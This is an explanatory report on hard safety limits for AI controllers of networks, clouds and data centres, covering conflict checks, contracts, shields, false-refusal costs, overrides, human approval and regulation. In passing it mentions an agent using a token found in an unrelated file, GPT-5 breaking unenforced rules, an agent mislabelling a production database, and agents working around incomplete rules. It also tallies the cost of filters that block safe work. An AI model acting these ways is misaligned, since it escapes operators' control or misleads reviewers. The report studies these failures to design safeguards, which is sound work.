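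*Cost-Aware Conflict Triage for xApp Control Conflicts in Open RAN* (Wadud, Golpayegani and Afraz, 2026) describes an earlier method from the same group, which weighs the benefit of each intervention against drawbacks such as computing, extra messages, delay and instability. It reports that the method intervened immediately in only 20% of about 118 conflicts per simulated run, and that its net benefit per intervention was 3.9 times that of always intervening. But always intervening produced more benefit in total, 0.034 per conflict compared with 0.027. A simpler rule, to intervene whenever the expected benefit outweighs the drawbacks, produced 0.047. The researchers calculated these scores with their own formula, so the results don't show how much users would gain.

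### Watching the assumptions behind a decision

All these methods look for conflicting actions. In September 2026, Belter and Głąbowski proposed also keeping track of why each action was acceptable. They represent a decision as

*d* = (*a*, α, δ),

where *a* is the action, α is the set of assumptions that make it safe, and δ lists what it depends on, such as shared resources and other controllers. The decision is valid at time *t* if

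State(*t*) ⊨ α and Dependencies(*t*) ≈ δ.

The first condition is that the network's current state satisfies the assumptions. The second is that the dependencies are unchanged or still within acceptable limits, which someone has to define.

In their example, an energy controller decides to switch off a carrier, a block of radio frequencies that a cell uses. It assumes that traffic is low, the remaining capacity is sufficient and no other controller needs the carrier. Another controller then forecasts a rise in traffic, so the decision is no longer valid. An assurance layer between the controllers and the network detects the change and lowers the carrier's power instead of switching it off. In other cases, the layer could accept, delay or reject an action, or undo one that has already taken effect. Its choice depends on the controllers' priorities, the possible harm, the time available and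 how easily the action can be reversed.

On the shared link, the assumption behind each request would be that the load is at most 7. Once A has acted, the load is 8, so the assumption behind B's request no longer holds, and the layer rejects the request or reduces it to 2. The layer must still perform its final check and the action as one step, because otherwise the load can change between them and the original race returns.

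A neural network does not come with a list of its assumptions. Belter and Głąbowski suggest assembling one from the operator's policies, the conditions recorded when the controller decided, methods for explaining the model, and its past behaviour. If the list is incomplete, the layer treats the decision as valid only while the recorded conditions stay the same. This cautious rule could cause many false refusals in a network whose traffic changes constantly.

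The extra check also has to fit into the control loop. If a loop has 100 milliseconds, and the controller needs 60 to decide and the network needs 25 to apply the action, the layer has 15 left. Comparing every pair among *N* controllers takes *N*(*N* − 1)/2 comparisons, or 190 for 20 controllers, so the layer would examine only pairs that share a dependency. None of this has experimental support yet. The paper gives a worked scenario and an outline of the design, and leaves the delay, the scalability and the rules for resolving conflicts to future tests.

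### Promises that other controllers can rely on

Controllers can avoid checking with one another before every action if each guarantees in advance that it will stay within a limit. In an *assume-guarantee contract*, a controller guarantees something about its own behaviour on the assumption that others keep their guarantees. For the shared link, A could guarantee to add at most 3 and B at most 2. There must also be a guarantee that the existing traffic will not exceed 5. The total can then never exceed 10, and neither controller has to wait for the other. However, B cannot add 3 even when A is adding nothing.

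Controllers can depend on each other's guarantees for safety without circular reasoning if each can meet its own guarantee at the next step as long as the others have met theirs so far. If all the guarantees hold at the start, they then hold at every later step.

A controller with a learned component may violate its contract, so the system needs a way to enforce it. *A Component-Based Simplex Architecture for High-Assurance Cyber-Physical Systems* (2017) combines contracts with the Simplex architecture. Uncertified controllers can run, while runtime checks ensure that the contracts and the system-wide invariants that follow from them still hold.

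*A Distributed Simplex Architecture for Multi-Agent Systems* gives each controller its own backup and switch, and obtains the limits from a formula. If two controllers' actions *u*₁ and *u*₂ must together satisfy *Pu*₁ + *Qu*₂ ≤ *b*, each backup controller has to stay within half of the total:

*Pu*₁ ≤ *b*/2 and *Qu*₂ ≤ *b*/2.

These limits apply only when the link is close to overload. Suppose each of the link's two controllers can add at most 3 per step, or 6 together. At a load of 3, the link has 7 to spare, so both can act freely. At a load of 5, it has only 5 to spare, so both switch to their backups, which may add at most 2.5 each. Both requests for 3 then fail, although the link could have carried one of them. As in the Neural Simplex Architecture, the main controllers regain control only when the margin is wider than the one that triggered the switch.

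In a simulation of 15 moving robots, ordinary flocking rules repeatedly brought some of them too close together. With the distributed architecture, the robots always stayed far enough apart, and the backup controllers were in control only 2.47% of the time on average. The proof assumes that all the robots are of the same type, use the same backup and switching rule, and sense their neighbours accurately. Controllers for radio, cloud and cooling equipment differ too much to meet these conditions. Contracts suit them better because the limits can differ in size and apply to different quantities, but engineers have to negotiate and write each contract.

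### Dependencies, timescales and owners

Every method in this section requires someone to know what the controllers share. A lock on the link doesn't prevent a conflict between two controllers that interact through a power supply nobody listed. Testing can reveal some hidden connections. Brach del Prever and colleagues run applications in a test network before deployment, compare their effects on performance, and reject combinations whose conflict exceeds the operator's tolerance. But testing can miss a conflict that appears only under certain conditions. In the experiment by Sultana and colleagues, a test with two phones would have found no conflict.

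Controllers that work at different speeds are also hard to coordinate. If an rApp reviews its settings every hour and an xApp acts every 100 milliseconds, the xApp can act 36,000 times between two reviews. Re-examining the hourly decision after every action would be impractical, and an hour-long lock would stop the xApp from working. A contract could require the xApp to keep a quantity within a stated range for the whole hour. But the range has to be wide enough for the xApp to respond to sudden changes in traffic, which leaves less capacity for the rApp to plan with.

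Brach del Prever and colleagues consider it impractical to put one controller in charge of everything, even within one radio network, because it would have to choose among too many combinations of actions in real time. A single point of commitment avoids this problem because it only checks proposals, but every controller has to follow its decisions. Within one company, managers can require this and decide which goals take priority. But Belter and Głąbowski list as an open question how to rank controllers whose goals are not comparable, such as radio performance and cloud costs.

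Separate companies are unlikely to let each other lock their routers or see how their controllers work, but a contract reveals much less. One company can promise to send at most 3 gigabits per second over a shared link, and the other can measure the traffic where the networks meet and drop any excess. Promises about what happens inside a network are harder to check. A company that rents cables from two suppliers, so that one can replace the other, may be unable to confirm that the cables run through separate ducts.

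## What hard limits cost, and how they compare with the alternatives

Locks make controllers wait, contracts leave capacity idle, and safety filters sometimes block safe actions. Operators accept these losses to avoid rarer, larger ones, so the value of a hard constraint depends on how often each kind of loss occurs and how large it is. It also depends on the alternatives, such as having people approve actions or introducing changes gradually.

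### Caution, delay and upkeep

A controller that has to stay close to a trusted policy gives up some of the benefit of learning. Yang and colleagues, whose method limits a learned policy's total cost relative to a trusted one, calculated how large this loss can be. In simplified form, the expected loss of reward is at most the average over possible runs of

Σₕ *L*ₕ max(0, η − *r*ₕ).

Here η is the largest gap between the best unrestricted policy's action and the trusted policy's action, and *r*ₕ is the largest departure from the trusted action the method allows at step *h*. *L*ₕ is the most the reward can change per unit of departure. Suppose the trusted controller applies 3 units of cooling, the best policy would apply 1, and the method allows a departure of 0.5. The gap is 2 units, which exceeds the allowance by 1.5. If each unit is worth $4 per step, the restriction costs at most $6 per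 step. With an allowance of 2 units, the restriction would cost nothing.

If the limit rules out the best policy, training cannot recover the lost performance. Uncertainty adds to the loss, because the controller's allowance for departing from the trusted policy depends on how sharply costs and states can respond to an action. If engineers overestimate this sensitivity, the guarantee still holds but the controller has less freedom. A controller that has stayed close to the trusted policy can depart further from it later, which recovers part of the loss.

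Checks also take time. A 10-second check on each command adds 10 minutes to a repair that needs 60 commands. If the outage costs $5,000 a minute, the checks add $50,000. Simple rule engines add only milliseconds, so the delay comes mainly from solvers and from language models used as judges.

Finally, someone has to write the constraints and keep them up to date. The first version may need correcting, as it did at the two commercial cooling sites. New equipment or a new supplier can make a correct rule wrong. If an operator has 200 rules and an engineer spends two hours on each one twice a year, the reviews take 800 hours a year, about half of one person's working time.

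### How much a false refusal can cost

Suppose an agent takes 10,000 actions a day, of which 10 are unsafe and would each cause $50,000 of damage. A filter stops nine of these but also blocks 200 safe actions. It prevents 9 × $50,000 = $450,000 of damage a day, so its value depends on the cost of each false refusal:

| Cost of one false refusal | Damage prevented per day | Cost of false refusals per day | Net result per day |
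|---|---|---|---|
| $500 | $450,000 | $100,000 | $350,000 gain |
| $2,250 | $450,000 | $450,000 | Break-even |
| $2,500 | $450,000 | $500,000 | $50,000 loss |

This filter stops 90% of unsafe actions and blocks only 2% of safe ones. But unsafe actions are so rare that 200 of its 209 refusals, or 96%, are false positives. In *Principles for the Secure Integration of Artificial Intelligence in Operational Technology* (2025), the US cybersecurity agency CISA and eight partner agencies advise operators to compare false positives with the base rate of true ones.

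A false refusal does little harm if the agent quickly finds a permitted way to do the same thing, but much more if it stops a repair while customers wait. The safe success rate reflects part of this difference, because a task that stalls after a refusal does not count as completed.

A narrower rule can be more cost-effective. Suppose a rule covers only the deletion of live data, and each day it stops three of the ten unsafe actions and wrongly blocks two safe ones. It prevents only $150,000 of damage a day, but it pays for itself unless each false refusal costs more than $75,000.

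The calculation uses average losses, which can be misleading when a loss would be disastrous. A company that would not survive losing its only customer database should pay more than the average loss to prevent it, for the same reason people buy insurance.

### Emergencies and overrides

Refusing an action can be unsafe when an outage needs an unusual remedy. According to Fierce Network's *Telcos pick up the pace to Level 4 autonomous networks*, T-Mobile's network made about 30,000 antenna adjustments during a severe winter storm in January 2026 to keep customers connected. A daily limit on adjustments that looks sensible in normal weather might have blocked many of them. A rule against editing live DNS entries by hand would have prolonged the DynamoDB outage, because engineers ended its first phase with manual edits to those entries.

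Sharma and Pursiainen (2026), in *Resilience Meets Autonomy*, argue that crises in critical infrastructure often go beyond what an AI system's designers anticipated or its training data covered. The system may then fail to act or repeat an earlier response that no longer fits. Fixed rules have the same weakness, because the people who write them also have certain conditions in mind.

Operators can deal with this by letting staff override a rule in an emergency, but that brings back the risk the rule was meant to remove. An emergency is also a bad time to rely on staff judgment, since Sharma and Pursiainen note that stress and information overload make people's attention more selective. In the example with 209 refusals a day, staff who learn that 96% are false may start to override all of them, and the filter then prevents nothing. If they override the 200 false refusals but also three of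 the nine justified ones, the company loses $150,000 a day.

A good override suspends one named rule for a short time, requires a second person and leaves a record. The agent must not be able to use it, so the override's password or token has to be stored where the agent cannot reach it. The PocketOS agent found its token in an unrelated file and could have found an override key the same way. Some protection can also remain in place during an override. For example, an engineer could take a faulty database out of service immediately while the cloud provider still keeps the data for 48 hours.

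### Accepting a small probability of harm

A *chance constraint* requires a condition to hold with at least a stated probability. For the server room that must not exceed 27 °C, it could be

Pr(*x*′ ≤ 27) ≥ 0.99,

where *x*′ is the next temperature. Suppose the room is already at 27 °C and the servers produce at most 3 units of heat. A hard constraint requires 3 units of cooling. If the heat is at most 2.7 units in 99% of steps, the chance constraint requires only 2.7, which saves 10% of the cooling.

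The drawback of this saving is that, if the room stays near its limit, the temperature will exceed 27 °C in about three of the day's 288 five-minute steps. Most operators would accept this because the excess in this example is at most 0.15 °C. A 1% chance of tripping a circuit breaker every five minutes would be unacceptable.

Hamel-De le Court, Belardinelli and Goodall (2025), in *Probabilistic Shielding for Safe Reinforcement Learning*, limit the probability of *ever* reaching an unsafe state during a run. Their shield gives the controller a risk budget:

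1. For each state *s*, a program calculates β(*s*), the lowest probability of eventually reaching an unsafe state that any policy could achieve. It rounds this figure up slightly, because an underestimate would undermine the guarantee.
2. The controller starts with a budget *q* equal to the permitted probability *p*.
3. Before each action *a*, the controller assigns a budget *q*(*s*′) to each possible next state *s*′. These budgets must satisfy Σ *P*(*s*, *a*, *s*′)*q*(*s*′) ≤ *q* and *q*(*s*′) ≥ β(*s*′), where *P*(*s*, *a*, *s*′) is the probability of reaching *s*′.

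Suppose the remaining risk budget is 5%. Restarting a server leaves it healthy with probability 0.9 and degraded with probability 0.1. The lowest achievable future risk is 1% from the healthy state and 30% from the degraded one. The restart therefore needs a budget of at least 0.9 × 1% + 0.1 × 30% = 3.9%, so the shield permits it. If the probability of degradation were 0.2, the restart would need 6.8%, and the shield would not permit it on its own. The full method also allows a random choice between a risky action and a safer one if their average risk fits the budget.

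This method is most useful when no action is completely safe. An ordinary shield then has no winning region, so it cannot offer any action, but a probabilistic shield can keep the risk low. The researchers proved that the probability of reaching an unsafe state stays below *p* during and after training if the engineers know the probabilities that matter for safety.

In tests on six small simulated problems, the shielded controllers stayed within their limits and collected more reward than two common methods for learning under constraints. They learned somewhat more slowly than an unrestricted controller, and much more slowly when the obvious route was dangerous. In the test closest to networking, a controller filled a streaming buffer at a fast or slow rate for 40 steps. It was penalized whenever the buffer was empty, and the probability of choosing the fast rate more than 20 times had to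 stay below 0.1%. A simple counter that blocked the 21st fast choice could have enforced this limit without a probabilistic method.

The permitted probability also applies to a single run. A limit of 0.1% per run allows an average of one violation in 1,000 runs. Yang and colleagues cite this as a reason to guarantee that the limit holds at every step of every run. In their test on scheduling computing work to reduce carbon emissions, their method never broke its limit, while ordinary reinforcement learning and a version with average constraints sometimes did.

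### Asking a person to approve

Sharma and Pursiainen distinguish four roles for people who oversee AI in infrastructure:

| Role | What the person does | Suggested use |
|---|---|---|
| None in routine operation | The system acts alone, within preset limits and with a fallback | Balancing electrical load within milliseconds |
| Supervisor | Watches, and can interrupt or take over | Steady operation and predictive maintenance |
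| Gatekeeper | Must approve an action before it happens | Restoring or reconfiguring a service |
| Commander | Sets the goals, limits and rules for escalation | Large failures and unexpected crises |

The scheme rests on argument and earlier literature rather than experiments, but its point about speed is clearly right, since nobody can approve radio scheduling decisions that must be made in under 10 milliseconds. CISA similarly warns that when AI directly controls equipment, a problem can escalate before operators notice it.

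People also have limited attention. Reviewing each of the 10,000 daily actions for one minute would take 167 hours, or 21 people working eight-hour shifts. They would see 999 safe actions for every unsafe one, which would make it hard to stay alert. CISA adds that false alarms distract operators, and that people who rely heavily on AI can overlook problems the AI misses and lose the skill to run equipment by hand.

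Human approval works best for rare, serious actions that can wait, and a filter can help select them. The filter could send its 209 refusals a day to a person instead of blocking them. One in 23 of the refused actions would be unsafe, and at five minutes each, the reviews would take about 17 hours a day. At $100 an hour, each review would cost about $8, plus the cost of the delay. A filter that loses money when a false refusal costs $2,500 could then pay for itself, as long as the reviewers recognise most of the unsafe actions.

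The reviewer needs information that does not come from the agent. If the agent mislabels a production database as staging in its summary, a reviewer who reads only the summary will probably approve deleting it.

### Trying a change on a small part first

In a staged rollout, the operator applies a change to a few machines or sites, watches the results, and then extends the change to more. If something goes wrong, the operator restores the previous version. Nobody has to specify every possible fault in advance, so this method can catch problems that no rule covers. It suits changes that are easy to undo and whose effects appear quickly.

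The first stage must be large enough to reveal the fault. Suppose a new release fails at one site in 50. A trial at 10 sites has about an 82% chance (0.98¹⁰) of showing no failure. The operator would need 149 sites for a 95% chance of seeing at least one failure. Some faults appear only at peak traffic or when most sites have the new version.

CISA recommends testing first on infrastructure built for that purpose, then on more realistic systems with real hardware, and only then on live systems. The Chinese data centre that tested a learned cooling controller also extended the controller's use in stages. This limited how much equipment a bad policy could have affected, but no violations occurred, so the test does not show how much harm the gradual start prevented.

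Rollback needs an intact earlier version, which the DynamoDB automation had deleted. Staging cannot undo an irreversible action. If an agent deletes the only copy of the data for 1% of customers, stopping the rollout protects the other 99% but does not bring the lost data back. Some components, such as a central directory, have no small part on which to try a change first.

### Relying on more capable models

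Operators could instead wait for models that make fewer mistakes. Models have improved quickly at planning and at translating requests into formal tasks, and a capable model can recognise an unusual situation that a fixed rule does not cover. But GPT-5 still broke rules in the Agent-C tests when nothing enforced them. Newer models probably do better, but each operator still needs to know how often they fail on its own infrastructure.

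A filter can become less valuable as the model becomes more capable. Suppose the model in the earlier calculation is replaced by one that takes one unsafe action a day instead of ten, and the filter's accuracy stays the same. The filter now prevents about $45,000 of damage a day, but its false refusals still cost $100,000 a day at $500 each. It therefore loses about $55,000 a day instead of gaining $350,000.

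However, operators tend to give better systems more authority. If the new model controls larger systems, where an unsafe action causes $500,000 of damage, the filter again prevents $450,000 of damage a day and breaks even at $2,250 per refusal. This threshold depends on the error rate multiplied by the damage per error. The number of actions does not affect it, because more actions increase the benefits and costs in the same proportion.

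Zhang and colleagues argue that a system's degree of automation is an unreliable guide to whether it can be trusted to change a network. They distinguish between what a system can infer, what it can verify and what it has permission to execute. A more capable model improves inference and may help with verification. The operator decides what the system may execute, and that decision largely determines how much damage the system can do.

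When a limit blocks an action, a more capable agent can find a permitted alternative more often, so the limit prevents less useful work. But such an agent can also find more ways around an incomplete rule, even without intending harm. It is therefore safer to enforce a limit at the database or router itself than at one of the tools that can reach it.

Greater capability thus weakens the case for broad filters that block many actions on suspicion, but it does not similarly weaken the case for a few strict limits on irreversible actions. Such limits rarely interfere with a reliable agent, and they become more valuable as it gains access to more important systems.

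### The falling cost of specifications and proofs

Exact limits are also becoming easier to write. Proofs about systems software used to require years of specialist work. The proof of the seL4 operating-system kernel, announced in 2009, took about 20 person-years for some 8,700 lines of code.

Results from 2025 and 2026 suggest that AI can now do much of this kind of work. Coding agents have cheaply extended a network verifier, an AI assistant has helped DynamoDB's engineers model their DNS automation, and Aleph has produced computer-checked mathematical proofs.

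These examples can't be compared directly with seL4, because they cover different kinds of work and none measures the cost of a complete proof for a production system. But the reason for the savings applies to machine-checked proofs in general. The proof checker rejects invalid proofs, so an engineer can use a proof from an unreliable model without reading every step. The model can try many times and cheaply redo the proof whenever the software changes.

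No such checker can confirm that a specification matches what people want. Translation errors have become much rarer in simple tasks, but someone who understands the service still has to review the result. In the example of 200 rules, if a model prepares each review and the engineer needs half an hour instead of two hours, the annual work falls from 800 hours to 200. Most of the remaining work is judgement, such as deciding whether a short outage is acceptable during a repair.

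### TM Forum's autonomy levels

The telecom industry mostly measures progress by autonomy. TM Forum, an industry association, grades networks from Level 0 (manual operation) to Level 5 (full autonomy). At Level 3, machines assist with decisions under human oversight. At Level 4, the network makes decisions by itself.

An operator can claim Level 4 for particular jobs without running its whole network at that level. Telecoms Tech News' *Level 4 autonomous networks explained* (2026) points out that Level 4 applies to "select scenarios" and Level 5 to "all scenarios". For example, a company might handle radio network faults at Level 4 while engineers still approve every routing change.

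A TM Forum report from March 2026, summarised by Fierce Network, found most operators between Levels 2 and 3. In a survey of 125 people at 80 companies, 21% said their company was at Level 3 or above overall, up from 19% a year earlier. A study by the consultancy Accenture rated operators much lower, placing 79% at Level 0 or 1. TM Forum found its own assessment tool too subjective and is revising it, so none of these percentages is precise.

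Operators mainly report savings and faster repairs. China Mobile says that reaching Level 4 in its network operations centres cut back-office maintenance staffing by more than 30% and average repair time by 30%. In a trial in eastern Indonesia, Telkomsel reduced lost wireless traffic by 12.6% and repair time by 6%. These figures do not show how often the software took a harmful action or what would have stopped it.

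The levels describe how much a network does without people, not how much it relies on hard constraints. A Level 4 system could rely entirely on a learned policy, while a Level 2 system might check every change with a formal verifier.

### The CISA guidance

CISA and its partners, from seven countries in all, published their guidance on 3 December 2025. It covers *operational technology*, meaning systems that monitor or control physical equipment. This includes a data centre's cooling and power controls, but generally not software that only changes routes or cloud settings.

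The agencies recommend limiting active control by AI unless a person is involved in the decision. They advise operators to set safe operating bounds, keep a way to return to conventional automation or manual control, and define the thresholds for doing so. They write that large language models "almost certainly should not" make safety decisions in these environments. They also advise operators to consider, before adopting AI, whether an established technology would meet their needs.

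This guidance comes closer to recommending hard limits than TM Forum's levels do. Its operating bounds resemble a safety filter, and its fallback resembles a backup controller. But the guidance is voluntary and does not require proof that either works. It also suggests that operators can move from fixed thresholds to anomaly detection as they gain experience, which would replace an exact limit with a statistical one.

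### The EU AI Act

The European Union's AI Act is binding, but it covers only a small part of the software that runs networks and clouds. Its strictest relevant duties apply to "high-risk" systems, which include safety components of critical digital infrastructure. According to the law firm McCann FitzGerald's *Critical Infrastructure Spotlight*, the European Commission's draft guidelines set two conditions for these components. The system must directly protect the physical integrity of the infrastructure, and authorities must have designated the organisation using it as a "critical entity" under a separate EU directive.

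The European Commission's *Critical Infrastructure* page lists an AI system that controls fire alarms in a cloud computing centre as an example of a high-risk system. Systems that optimise a network, predict its load or manage trouble tickets are not high-risk. An LLM agent that changes routes would therefore probably not be high-risk either, even though one mistake could disconnect many users without damaging equipment.

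Whether an AI system is classified as high-risk can depend on the design of the whole installation. In one of the Commission's examples, a system that forecasts demand for an electricity grid is not high-risk because separate systems handle the core safety functions. By the same reasoning, a learned cooling controller that only saves energy, while independent equipment prevents overheating, would probably not be high-risk, but one that provided the protection itself might be.

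For high-risk systems, the Act requires documentation, robustness, incident reports and monitoring after release. It does not prohibit fully automated operation, but people must be able to oversee the system. Sharma and Pursiainen note that oversight measures can include, where relevant, built-in hard limits that the system cannot override.

These duties were due to apply from 2 August 2026, but an amendment that took effect on 27 July 2026 postponed them to 2 December 2027, according to the National Law Review. McCann FitzGerald says systems already in use by then will be exempt unless their design changes significantly, although those used by public authorities must comply by 2 August 2030. The guidelines on what counts as high-risk are still a non-binding draft, with the final version planned for the end of 2026, according to EU AI Regulation Decoded's *Draft high risk guidelines*.
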